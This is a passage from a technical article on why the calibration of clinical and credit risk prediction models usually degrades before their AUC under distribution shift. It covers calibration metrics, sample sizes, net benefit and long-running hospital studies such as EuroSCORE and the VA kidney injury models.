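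Calibration survives a change of mix only if the model's probability is right for every combination of inputs, not just on average at each score. Sadatsafavi and colleagues call this condition unrealistic in practice. Suppose the 800 borrowers who score 0.1 are really 400 with a 5% risk and 400 with a 15% risk. The model is calibrated at launch because the average is 10%. If only the riskier kind keeps applying, 15% of the borrowers scored 0.1 will default, although no individual's risk has changed. *Shift Happens* (2021) makes the general point that covariate shift can hurt any classifier whose probabilities are not already the best possible.

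The AUC result is therefore more dependable than the calibration result. A pure label shift leaves the AUC unchanged however good or bad the model is, but calibration holds under a pure covariate shift only if the model is close to perfect.

### Predicting effects from causes, and causes from effects

It is often hard to know in advance whether a new population will bring label shift or covariate shift, but the causal direction of the prediction can help.

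A prognostic model usually predicts an effect from its causes. It might use age and diabetes to predict whether a patient will have a heart attack in the next ten years. A diabetes clinic sees a different mix of patients from a general practice, so P(X) differs, but P(Y given X) is the same if the causes work the same way in both places. A model whose error is zero for every X has an average error of zero over any mix of X, provided the new mix contains no kinds of patient that were absent from the old one. Calibration therefore holds, while the AUC changes with the spread of risks.

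A diagnostic model usually predicts a cause from its effects, such as a stroke from a brain scan. Strokes make up a larger share of cases at a specialist stroke centre than at an ordinary hospital, so P(Y) differs, but a stroke looks much the same on a scan in either place. This is label shift, so AUC stays stable while calibration changes.

*On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance* (Webb and Ting, 2004) warns against assuming that a classifier's ROC curve, which the AUC summarises, stays the same when class frequencies change. In one of its examples, a golfer plays only when the weather is pleasant and the day is free. If the golfer starts to play more often, the weather or the golfer's schedule must have changed, so the inputs typical of each outcome may have changed too.

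Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accepted this for cases where the inputs cause the outcome, but argued that the ROC curve should stay the same where the outcome causes the inputs. An epidemic raises the number of infected people, but unless the organism mutates, infected people have the same symptoms as before. An ageing heating element in a factory produces more defective fluorescent tubes, but the defects look the same.

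The causal account implies that if a diagnostic model has the same AUC and calibration at two hospitals, the hospitals probably have similar patients, so the validation study has not tested the model very hard. A stable AUC with shifted calibration would be better evidence that the model can handle a new population.

One empirical test used 1,170 validations of 342 cardiovascular prediction models from a published review. It measured how much each model's AUC changed between the original study and the validation, as a proportion of the original AUC's distance above 0.5. The theory predicts that this change should vary less for diagnostic models than for prognostic ones. The variance was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

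That fits the theory, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic models, and those covered just 11 models. The test also relied on the crude rule that every diagnostic model predicts causes from effects. The review had no numerical data on calibration, so it could not test the other half of the theory, that calibration is more stable for prognostic models.

Real populations seldom differ in causes alone or in outcomes alone. Many diagnostic models use age, which is often a cause of the disease and never an effect of it. Fawcett and Flach mention mobile phone fraud, where both fraudsters and legitimate customers fall into several subgroups. If one type of fraud grows faster than the others, typical fraudster behaviour changes, and the ROC curve can change too.

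Medical tests have the same problem, known as the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses. About one in three found a significant link between a disease's prevalence and a test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage-point rise in prevalence.

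Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, argue that neither a prognostic marker's predicted risks nor its sensitivity and specificity should be expected to stay the same across populations. They model a yes-or-no marker, such as a BRCA1 mutation, and an outcome, such as breast cancer, that also depends on unmeasured causes. In their model, predicted risks carry over to a new population only if the marker is the only cause whose frequency differs. Sensitivity and specificity did not stay fixed in any of the scenarios they modelled.

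Their numerical example suggests why calibration still often worsens more than AUC. The marker and the unmeasured causes all become more common, and the outcome's frequency rises from 47% to 62%. Among people without the marker, the risk rises from 37.5% to 53%, so predictions based on the old population would be 16 percentage points too low for most people. Sensitivity rises from 0.40 to 0.43 and specificity falls from 0.88 to 0.82. The AUC of a yes-or-no marker is the average of the two, so it falls only from 0.64 to 0.63.

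### When the risks themselves change

Concept drift can change the risk of a given case, and its effect on the AUC depends on which cases become riskier or safer.

**A uniform change in risk.** Suppose the lender's mix of borrowers stays at 800 and 200, but a stronger economy makes everyone less likely to default. The risks fall to 4.7% and 40%, the same as after the label shift. The model still predicts 200 defaults, but only about 118 happen. The AUC rises slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77.

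The AUC moves this time because the mix of scores hasn't adjusted to the new base rate. Under label shift, 50 borrowers moved from the high group to the low group, which kept P(S given Y) fixed. The AUC won't always move in this direction. If the odds had risen by the same factor, to risks of 20% and 77%, it would have fallen to 0.71. In both cases the order of the groups is unchanged and the main problem is calibration.

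**Weakened predictors.** Suppose the score becomes less informative, perhaps because applicants have learned how to present themselves. The low group's risk rises to 15% and the high group's falls to 40%. The AUC drops to 0.625, and the model's probabilities are now too low for the low group and too high for the high group. The model still predicts 200 defaults and 200 happen, so comparing the mean prediction with the default rate doesn't reveal the change. The Brier score is 0.16, the same as a constant forecast of 20% would get.

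Sadatsafavi and colleagues' 2021 example follows the same pattern. Halving the predictor's effect lowers the AUC from 0.740 to 0.641, just as halving its spread did, but this time the model is no longer calibrated. Halving both lowers the AUC to 0.584.

**Reordered cases.** If the low group's risk rose to 22.5% and the high group's fell to 10%, the AUC would be 0.44, below the 0.5 expected from random scores. The total number of defaults would again match the predicted 200. Adjusting the scores without changing their order would not raise the AUC.

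Some drift leaves all of these metrics unchanged. If the default risk fell to zero for half of the low group and doubled to 20% for the other half, the group as a whole would still default at 10%. The joint distribution of scores and outcomes would be the same as at launch, so the AUC, calibration and Brier score would not change, and the drift would show up only in a breakdown by subgroup.

### Telling a changed mix from a faulty model

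A lower AUC can therefore mean that the cases have become more alike or that the model has become wrong. One way to tell which is to compare it with the AUC that the current scores would produce if every probability were correct. Calculating this second AUC requires no outcomes, because each borrower scored 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a default and 0.4 of a repayment. The rest of the calculation is as before.

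For the lender with safer applicants, the expected and observed AUCs are both 0.61, so the change in mix explains the whole fall. For the lender with weakened predictors, the expected AUC is still 0.75 but the observed AUC is 0.625, so the fall comes from the model. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* adds another benchmark, the AUC after refitting the model to the new data. It also suggests comparing the spread of the model's predictions in the old and new populations to check the mix directly.

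Sadatsafavi and colleagues extend the comparison from the AUC to the whole ROC curve and turn it into a statistical test of calibration. The expected and observed curves stay close together when every log-odds is off by the same constant, so the test also compares the mean prediction with the base rate. After the label shift in the running example, the expected AUC is 0.72 and the observed AUC is 0.75, a gap that could easily be noise, but the mean prediction is 17.5% and the base rate is 10%.

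### Broken and missing inputs

Faulty inputs can produce any of these patterns, depending on the fault. If a sensor starts to read too high by a fixed amount, a logistic regression model adds the same constant to every log-odds. The order of the cases doesn't change, so only calibration fails. If the sensor becomes noisy instead, the scores vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome, so the AUC falls and the predictions become too extreme.

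The effect of missing inputs depends on how the system handles them. Suppose the data feed fails for a random half of the lender's borrowers, and the system gives each of them the base rate of 0.2. Those 500 borrowers default at 20%, and the rest default at the same rates as before, so calibration is perfect at every score, but the AUC falls to 0.69. If the system instead treats an empty field as a good sign and gives those borrowers 0.1, the AUC falls to 0.625 and the model predicts 150 defaults when 200 happen.

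Changing how predictors are measured can have large effects on performance metrics. In *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020) looked at clinical models whose predictors were measured differently in the original study and in the validation. Changes in AUC ranged from −0.08 to +0.08, and changes in the scaled Brier score, a skill score that also responds to calibration, ranged from −0.40 to +0.16.

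### Which fails first

For a model that is calibrated at launch, the conditions are as follows.

- **Calibration fails alone** if the base rate changes while P(S given Y) stays the same, or if something distorts the scores without changing their order. A uniform change in risk comes close, since it moves the AUC only a little.
- **Discrimination fails alone** if the event frequency at each score stays correct but the scores become less spread out. Safer applicants and a failed feed with a sensible default both did this.
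- **Both fail** if the predictors weaken, the cases change order or the inputs become noisy. They also fail together when several shifts coincide, as probably happens in a pandemic. In a model for older COVID-19 patients, *The influence of the dynamic context of the pandemic* (2025) found that both got slightly worse in the second and third waves and much worse in the fourth.

If the AUC has fallen but the histogram of scores looks as it did at launch, calibration has failed too. This is because the distribution of scores completely determines the AUC when every score still matches its event frequency.

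Calibration usually fails before AUC does because it is the stricter requirement. It requires the model's average prediction to match the current base rate, which changes for many reasons that the inputs don't capture. AUC only requires that events still tend to score higher than non-events.

Calibration failures of this kind are also easier to detect. With 100 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, the AUC in the running example has a standard error of about 0.025, so a fall of 0.03 could be due to chance. After the label shift, the gap between the mean prediction and the default rate is about eight standard errors. A team may therefore notice the calibration failure before the fall in AUC, even if both began on the same day.

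Several shifts can happen at once, so it makes sense to track both the AUC and the expected calibration error. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) treats the two as a pair that changes over time, without assuming any particular kind of shift.

The table shows the effect of applying each change separately to the launch model, which had an AUC of 0.75, a reliability of 0 and a skill of 0.25 against a base-rate forecast.

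| Change | What fails | AUC | Mean prediction | Observed rate | Reliability (lower is better) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate halves (label shift) | Calibration | 0.75 | 17.5% | 10% | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| Every score is halved | Calibration | 0.75 | 10% | 20% | 0.020 | 0.13 |
| Safer applicants (covariate shift) | Discrimination | 0.61 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 | 0.11 |
| Risk falls for everyone (concept drift) | Calibration | 0.77 | 20% | 11.8% | 0.010 | 0.09 |
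| Predictors weaken (concept drift) | Both | 0.63 | 20% | 20% | 0.010 | 0 |
| Groups change order (concept drift) | Both | 0.44 | 20% | 20% | 0.063 | −0.38 |
| Half the inputs missing, scored 0.2 | Discrimination | 0.69 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.13 |
| Half the inputs missing, scored 0.1 | Both | 0.63 | 15% | 20% | 0.003 | 0.09 |

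## Measuring calibration from live outcomes

Live outcomes arrive slowly, so a team has to decide how detailed a calibration check its data can support. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) set out four increasingly strict levels of calibration in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*.

| Level | Requirement | Check | Data needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average prediction equals the base rate | Observed-to-expected ratio | About 100 events for a 20% margin of error | Errors in opposite directions |
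| Weak | Predictions are also neither too extreme nor too timid overall | Calibration intercept and slope | At least 100 events and 100 non-events | Errors confined to part of the range |
| Moderate | Of cases given 30%, about 30% have the event, and so on for every probability | Smoothed calibration curve | At least 200 events and 200 non-events | Groups that share a score but differ in risk |
| Strong | The probability is right for every combination of inputs | Event frequency for each combination | Millions of cases, even with four simple inputs | Differences due to inputs the model lacks |

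### Ratio, intercept and slope

The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. A value below 1 means predictions are too high overall.

Weak calibration requires two logistic regressions of the outcomes on the model's predicted log-odds. The first fits

log-odds of the event = a + b × predicted log-odds,

and b is the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, so they are too high for risky cases and too low for safe ones. A slope above 1 means that they are too timid. The second regression fixes b at 1 and estimates only a, the calibration intercept. This is the constant that, added to every predicted log-odds, would make the average prediction match the base rate. A negative intercept means that predictions are too high.

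These are the values for some of the changes in the running example:

| Change | Observed/expected | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (launch) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Base rate halves | 0.57 | −0.81 | 1.00 |
| Risk falls for everyone | 0.59 | −0.81 | 1.00 |
| Every score is halved | 2.00 | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Predictors weaken | 1.00 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Groups change order | 1.00 | 0 | −0.37 |

The ratio misses the last two changes completely, and the slope misses the two before "every score is halved", so a team needs both. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, found the same with real patients. A model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack had a ratio of 1.01 but a slope of 0.72. A model that predicts breast cancer recurrence had a slope of 1.10, not clearly different from 1, but a ratio of 1.27.

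The direction of the error is hard to guess in advance. Van Calster and colleagues describe a coronary artery disease model from centres where 31% of patients had the disease. In Innsbruck, its predictions were too high (intercept −1.04) and too extreme (slope 0.63), although the higher disease rate there, 44%, might lead one to expect predictions that were too low.

### The calibration curve

A model can have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 and still give wrong probabilities, because those two numbers can only describe a straight line on the log-odds scale. In one simulation in the 2016 paper, the true risk depended on the logarithm of a blood marker, but the model used the raw value. The model had a perfect intercept and slope on the data used to fit it, as a standard logistic regression always does, but its probabilities were wrong over parts of the range.

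A smoothed calibration curve shows calibration errors. For each predicted probability, it estimates how often the event occurred among cases with similar predictions. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the curve follows the diagonal. The integrated calibration index is the average distance between the curve and the diagonal. It was 0.017 for the heart attack model and 0.109 for the breast cancer model.

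The curve also shows which predictions are wrong. The heart attack model was accurate up to a predicted risk of about 15% but predicted too many deaths above 20%. The older method of plotting ten equal-sized groups would have hidden most of this. Nine groups fell below 20% and the tenth averaged about 40%, so the plot would have shown nothing about higher predictions, where the errors were largest.

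### Why strong calibration is out of reach

A model with a perfect calibration curve can still misestimate risk for particular kinds of people. For example, the 800 borrowers scored 0.1 were a mix of 5% and 15% risks, so the model was wrong about all of them even though it was moderately calibrated.

Testing for strong calibration requires an observed frequency for every combination of inputs, which is impossible if even one input is continuous, such as blood pressure. The 2016 paper simulated a model that had four inputs with three possible values each, giving 81 combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations had a single patient, so their observed frequency was either 0 or 1. With 10,000 patients to build the model and 10,000 to test it, the observed frequencies still visibly differed from the predictions, even though the model had the correct form. With 10 million of each, they matched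 almost perfectly.

Building a strongly calibrated model is no easier. The model would need the right mathematical form, every nonlinear effect and interaction, unbiased estimates, and inputs whose measurement errors don't differ between sites. Van Calster and colleagues argue that aiming for strong calibration is counterproductive because it encourages overly complex models that fit noise. A realistic substitute is to check the average prediction in a few subgroups chosen in advance, such as regions or age bands. With too many subgroups, each has too few cases for a reliable result.

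### How expected calibration error misleads

Machine learning teams more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average absolute gap between predicted probability and event frequency across bins, usually 15 of equal width, weighted by each bin's share of predictions. After defaults halved in the running example, the ECE was 0.85 × 0.053 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.075.

Errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose half the cases in the bin from 0.1 to 0.2 score 0.11 and have a true risk of 19%, while the other half score 0.19 and have a true risk of 11%. The average prediction and the event frequency are both 15%, so the bin adds nothing to the expected calibration error (ECE). But a decision threshold of 15% would select the half with the lower true risk.

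Narrower bins reduce this problem but contain fewer cases, so chance creates gaps even when the model is perfectly calibrated. The ECE ignores the sign of these gaps, so they can't cancel out across bins. The launch model in the running example is perfectly calibrated, but its ECE would average about 0.012 in samples of 1,000 cases and 0.04 in samples of 100. A drop in monthly volume from 1,000 cases to 100 would therefore roughly triple the ECE even if the model stayed perfectly calibrated.

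*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured the bias in calibration error estimates by simulating data with a known calibration error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. The paper also estimated that detecting a calibration error of 2% takes more than 10,000 cases, and that with fewer than 500 cases, only errors above 10% are reliably detectable.

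The size of the bias also differs between models, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out, so the model with the lower ECE may not be better calibrated. Roelofs and colleagues used the ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. Their choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for only three of the ten classifiers.

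No choice of bins solves the problem in general. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a version of a known proof that no method can accurately estimate the squared form of the calibration error for every model and population, however large the sample. The difficult cases are those where the true risk changes erratically between neighbouring scores, which is unusual in practice.

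Several alternatives are better than the standard ECE:

- **Bins with equal numbers of cases** had less bias than bins of equal width in Roelofs and colleagues' tests.
- **A debiased ECE** subtracts an estimate of the gap due to chance. It did best among the binned methods when the model was perfectly calibrated, so it suits a model that is probably still healthy.
- **A sweep** uses as many bins as it can before the event frequency stops rising from bin to bin. It did best on simulations of realistic, miscalibrated models.
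- **RankECE**, Chatterjee and Barber's measure, needs no bins. It sorts cases by score, multiplies each case's error (outcome minus prediction) by the next case's error, and averages the products. Chance errors in neighbouring cases are unrelated, so they average out to zero, while a shared bias makes the products positive.

For a yes-or-no event with a few hundred outcomes, the intercept and slope are usually more useful than any of these because they also show the direction of the error. A team that must report an ECE can compare it with the ECEs a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same cases. To estimate those, the team simulates outcomes from the model's own probabilities many times and calculates the ECE each time.

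### How many outcomes are enough

The minimums of 100 and 200 in the table of levels are rules of thumb, and they apply to the number of cases in the smaller outcome class. At a base rate of 2%, collecting 200 events takes about 10,000 cases.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider these rules too crude, because precision also depends on how widely the scores are spread. They recommend choosing an acceptable margin of error for each metric and calculating the sample size from that. For the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E), the number of cases is

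N = (1 − base rate) / (base rate × SE²),

where SE is the standard error of ln(O/E). With 1,000 loans and a 20% default rate, the lender would know the ratio to within about 12%. The same precision at a 2% default rate would take 12,250 loans.

For a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19, estimating the AUC to within 0.05 either way takes 347 patients, but estimating the calibration slope to within 0.15 takes 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. With 100 events, simulated calibration curves for a perfectly calibrated model differed from one another by 20 to 25 percentage points over most of the range of predicted risk. With 200 events the spread was 15 to 20 points, and with 408 it was 5 to 15.

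So a curve from 100 events can look alarming when nothing is wrong. The required number of outcomes also limits how often a team can check. By the same method, the lender needs about 880 completed loans for each estimate of the slope, which might mean quarterly checks instead of weekly ones. (Frequent checks also produce more false alarms unless the alarm rule allows for them.)

### Does the miscalibration change any decisions?

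Some miscalibration is harmless. The heart attack model's errors were largest above a predicted risk of 30%, where doctors would treat a patient as high-risk anyway. Net benefit measures whether a model improves decisions at a given threshold, t:

Net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t).

The threshold determines how heavily false positives count against true positives. A 20% threshold means accepting four unnecessary actions for each useful one, so each false positive cancels a quarter of a true positive. Never acting has a net benefit of zero, so a model with a negative net benefit does more harm than never acting.

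Suppose the lender refuses loans when the predicted risk is above 50%. At launch, it refuses 120 people who would default and 80 who would repay, for a net benefit of 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04. After defaults halve, it refuses 60 who would default and 90 who would repay, and net benefit falls to −0.03. The lender would now do better to approve everyone, even though the AUC is still 0.75. With a 25% threshold, net benefit would still be positive, at 0.03, and correcting the probabilities would not change any decisions.

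A decision curve plots a model's net benefit across a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of acting on everyone and of acting on nobody. After the shift, the lender's curve is above both alternatives for thresholds from 10% to 40% and below zero from 40% to 60%. Only a lender whose threshold is in the second range urgently needs to repair the model.

Van Calster and colleagues prove that a moderately calibrated model never has a lower net benefit than acting on everyone or on nobody, which weak calibration does not guarantee. If the probabilities are right at each score, the cases above the threshold have a risk above it on average, so acting on them is worthwhile on average, while acting on the cases below it is not.

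### Late and missing outcomes

All of these metrics are reliable only if the recorded outcomes are complete and acting on the predictions did not change them. Both conditions often fail in live data.

Outcomes that arrive late can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose half of the lender's defaults happen in the first year of a two-year loan. After one year, a dashboard that counts all remaining loans as repaid would show 100 defaults against 200 predicted, so a perfectly calibrated model would seem to predict twice the true risk. Leaving out unfinished loans can make the model seem to underestimate risk, because defaults are known earlier than repayments. The simplest solution is to group loans by start date and wait until each group has run its full term. Riley and colleagues describe survival methods that can also use unfinished cases.

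A lender never sees loan outcomes for the applicants it refuses. If it refuses everyone scored 0.6, it only has outcomes for the 800 people scored 0.1. Because they all have the same score, the AUC drops to 0.5 and the slope can't be estimated, even though the model has not changed. The check at 0.1 is still valid if the score alone decided who got a loan. If loan officers also turned away applicants scored 0.1 whom they distrusted, the approved group would be less risky than its score of 0.1, and the model would seem to overestimate risk.

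Medicine has the same problem. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) discusses EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. Its developers used only data from patients who had the surgery, so its predictions may not hold for everyone being considered for it.

A holdout group would supply the missing outcomes, but slowly. If the lender approved a random 5% of the people it would otherwise refuse, it would make 10 extra loans per 1,000 applicants. It would need about 17,000 applicants to observe 100 defaults among those extra loans.

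### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Suppose a hospital uses the launch model to predict a complication, and a new treatment halves the risk for the 200 patients scored 0.6, so that 60 of them have the complication instead of 120. The AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.63 and the slope falls to 0.52, which is almost exactly what happens when predictors weaken. A team that looked only at these metrics might withdraw the model, even though using it had prevented 60 complications.

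The reverse mistake is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that has been treating everyone wants to reduce overtreatment, so it starts to treat only the patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but those tumours respond best to radiotherapy. These patients lose a treatment that would have helped them and die sooner, as the model predicted.

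The AUC rises as a result. Suppose that, if treated, 800 patients have a 10% risk of death within six months and 200 have a 60% risk. If withdrawing treatment from the 200 raises their risk to 80%, 40 more people die and the AUC goes from 0.75 to 0.81. A calibration check would detect that the risk was now higher than predicted. But if the team then corrected the probabilities, the model's predictions would be accurate again, and doctors would have an even stronger reason to withhold treatment.

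Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting where a single yes-or-no feature determines the prediction, the hospital previously treated either everyone or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only low-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |
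| Nobody treated | Only low-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |

They also prove that, in this setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. If the event rate among patients with a predicted risk of 60% is 60% both before and after deployment, then either their treatment did not change or the change had no effect.

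This result applies only to decisions that are meant to change the predicted outcome. A hospital that uses predicted admissions to plan its staffing doesn't change the number of admissions, so its model can stay calibrated and still be useful. In live data, an unrelated rise in risk could also offset the effect of a successful treatment, so stable calibration doesn't prove that a model has had no effect. The result still means that stable calibration is the wrong goal for a model meant to prevent the event it predicts.

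Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that models used to guide treatment predict the risk under each treatment option, such as the risk of a heart attack without statins. Checking those predictions requires a record of which treatment each patient received, and methods that account for why they received it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomized trial to test whether a model helps patients. The trial gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then compares their patients' outcomes. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is cheaper, but the difference may also reflect other changes in care over the same period.

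## What long-running hospital studies found

Hospitals provide the best evidence on whether calibration fails before discrimination. They record who died or fell ill, often for every patient over many years, so researchers can test how an unchanged model performs as patients and treatments change. Most of this evidence supports the claim that calibration deteriorates more easily than discrimination, but few studies show one failing after the other.

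### Ten years of heart surgery

*Dynamic Trends in Cardiac Surgery* followed one version of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, through 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011. The death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.76 to 0.37, so by the end the model predicted nearly three deaths for each one that happened. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

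The Brier decomposition gives a rough estimate of the damage. Its reliability term, which measures miscalibration, is at least the square of the gap between the mean prediction and the event rate. That gap was 1.5 percentage points at the start, which lowered the model's skill relative to a base-rate forecast by at least 0.006. By the end, the gap was 4.8 points and lowered skill by at least 0.085. The raw Brier score could still have improved, because the uncertainty term fell from 0.039 to 0.027 as deaths became rarer.

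The patients' mean age rose from 64.6 to 67.2, and the share who had only a coronary bypass fell from 67.5% to 51.2%. A riskier mix of patients would explain why the predictions rose, but not why fewer people died. If the risk for each kind of patient had stayed the same, the death rate should have risen roughly in line with the predictions, to about 5.6%, but the actual rate was half that.

Patients with similar recorded risk factors had become much less likely to die. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers 15 years of national data, found the same pattern. The death rate among patients in their eighties halved, to 4.4% in the final year, although their average EuroSCORE stayed high. The paper attributes much of the fall to better care during and around the operation, including anaesthesia, but adds that patients may also have become fitter for their age. EuroSCORE doesn't measure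 that kind of fitness, so its predictions can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

Better record-keeping could also have contributed. Van Calster and colleagues point out that deploying a model can improve the measurement of its inputs. If hospitals started to record risk factors more thoroughly, predicted risk would rise even if patients were no sicker.

A newer version, EuroSCORE II, had a similar problem in the Netherlands. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) assessed it at three-month intervals, using 103,404 operations from 2013 to 2019. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.89 and the observed-to-expected ratio from 0.50 to 0.95. The model overestimated risk throughout, so this is better evidence of lasting miscalibration than of gradual decay. Chance doesn't easily explain the change in the ratio, since the 95% confidence intervals for its lowest and highest values (0.46 to 0.61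 and 0.74 to 1.16) don't overlap. It could more easily explain the change in AUC, where the intervals for the lowest and highest values overlap.

### Seven kinds of model in veterans' hospitals

EuroSCORE is a logistic regression, so its problems might have been specific to simple models. Davis, Lasko and colleagues tested this at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). They used seven methods to predict which patients would develop acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) during their stay. The methods included logistic regression, neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They trained the models on admissions from 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012.

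The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75 for nine years, while the share of patients who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% and every model increasingly overestimated the risk. If the average prediction had stayed at 7.7%, the observed-to-expected ratio would have fallen to 0.81. The real ratio may have been lower, because patients were also getting older and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer, which would tend to raise the predictions.

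A companion study, *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018), examined models that predict death within 30 days of admission. It also used seven methods, training the models on admissions from 2006 and testing them on admissions from 2007 to 2013. In a thesis that covers both sets of models, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) reports that discrimination held up and calibration deteriorated for every method.

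Random forests and neural networks kept their calibration over time better than the regressions did. The exception was mortality, for which a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which shrinks the model's coefficients towards zero, did about as well as the random forest.

Davis links the growing overprediction to falling event rates. Among the kidney models, the methods' performance diverged at the same time as the relationship between predictors and outcome changed. Among the mortality models, Davis found that the random forest, neural network and L2-penalised regression were less susceptible to drift caused by a changing mix of patients.

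The mortality result makes sense if the regressions were already wrong for some kinds of patient, since random forests can capture interactions that a standard regression misses. But flexibility can't be the whole explanation, because the L2-penalised regression has the same simple form as an ordinary one. Ordinary regressions may also have fitted some noise in the 2006 data, and shrinking the coefficients would reduce this overfitting.

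This ranking of methods doesn't hold everywhere. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 in later periods, while the tree-based models had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93. Choosing a particular type of model therefore doesn't remove the need to check its calibration.

### More alerts at a German hospital

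Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, also checked whether miscalibration affected decisions. They used data from about 371,000 stays at two German hospitals, one a community hospital and the other a specialist heart and diabetes centre, to build separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury. They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on 2018 to 2021 at the community hospital and 2019 to 2021 at the specialist centre.

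None of the six models had a statistically significant change in AUC between any two years. But at the community hospital, the calibration curves for sepsis and delirium moved away from the diagonal at higher predicted risks. The sepsis curve at the specialist centre also shifted slightly. The kidney models stayed calibrated at both sites.

The ECE did not clearly rise, even for the models whose curves had shifted. Only about 2% of patients had sepsis or delirium, so probably too few patients had high predicted risks for errors in those predictions to affect the average.

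The researchers tested whether the kidney models looked stable only because they had more data and a more common outcome. They reduced the amount of data and, separately, the share of patients with kidney injury, but the models' calibration still did not shift. They suspect that the difference came from how hospitals recorded the outcomes. An algorithm identified kidney injury using fixed diagnostic criteria, while sepsis and delirium were identified from billing-style diagnosis codes assigned at discharge. If they are right, the miscalibration may partly reflect changes in coding habits.

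Alerts also became more common at the community hospital. The sepsis model flagged 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both years. The number of flagged patients per sepsis case therefore rose from about seven to ten. The researchers think alerts increased because patient records contained more and more observations. The trend began before the pandemic, and alert rates at the specialist centre stayed flat.

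Despite this, net benefit did not change significantly. The sepsis model's alert threshold was a predicted risk of 2.67%, which means that 36 false alarms cancel out one correctly flagged case in the net benefit calculation. The extra alerts therefore lowered net benefit by about as much as missing 1.5 of the roughly 17 sepsis cases per 1,000 patients would. A loss of that size is hard to detect statistically.

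Whether the loss matters depends on how many extra false alarms are acceptable for each additional illness caught. The researchers argue that a missed illness is far worse than the nuisance of an alert, but they chose the threshold to balance the rates of missed cases and false alarms, without asking clinicians how many false alarms they would accept. A ward already short of nurses might not consider 45% more alerts minor.

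### Cases where discrimination also fell

AUC drops most when models are moved to new populations. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, ran 158 validations of 104 published models on patients from clinical trials. The median AUC was 0.76 in the original studies and 0.64 in the trials.

Some of this drop occurred because trials select patients by strict criteria, which makes them more alike. Gulati and colleagues compared each AUC with the one that correct predictions would have produced, and attributed about half of the drop to this narrower mix of patients. Van Calster and colleagues, summarizing the same study, put that share at about a third, because adjusting for patient characteristics raised the median AUC only from 0.64 to 0.68. On either estimate, much of the loss came from the models themselves.

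Calibration was poor too, with a median slope of 0.77 in trials whose patients closely resembled those in the original study and 0.59 in the others. For 91% of the models, there was at least one decision threshold between half and twice the event rate at which using the model was worse than treating everyone or treating nobody.

We can't tell from these results which metric fails first over time, because each validation tested a model only once on a different group of people. The closely matched trials are a better guide to what happens at a hospital that keeps seeing its own patients. In those trials, the AUC's margin above 0.5 shrank by about 30%, and roughly two thirds of that loss came from the narrower mix of patients. For a model that started at 0.76, the remaining third would lower the AUC by only about 0.03.

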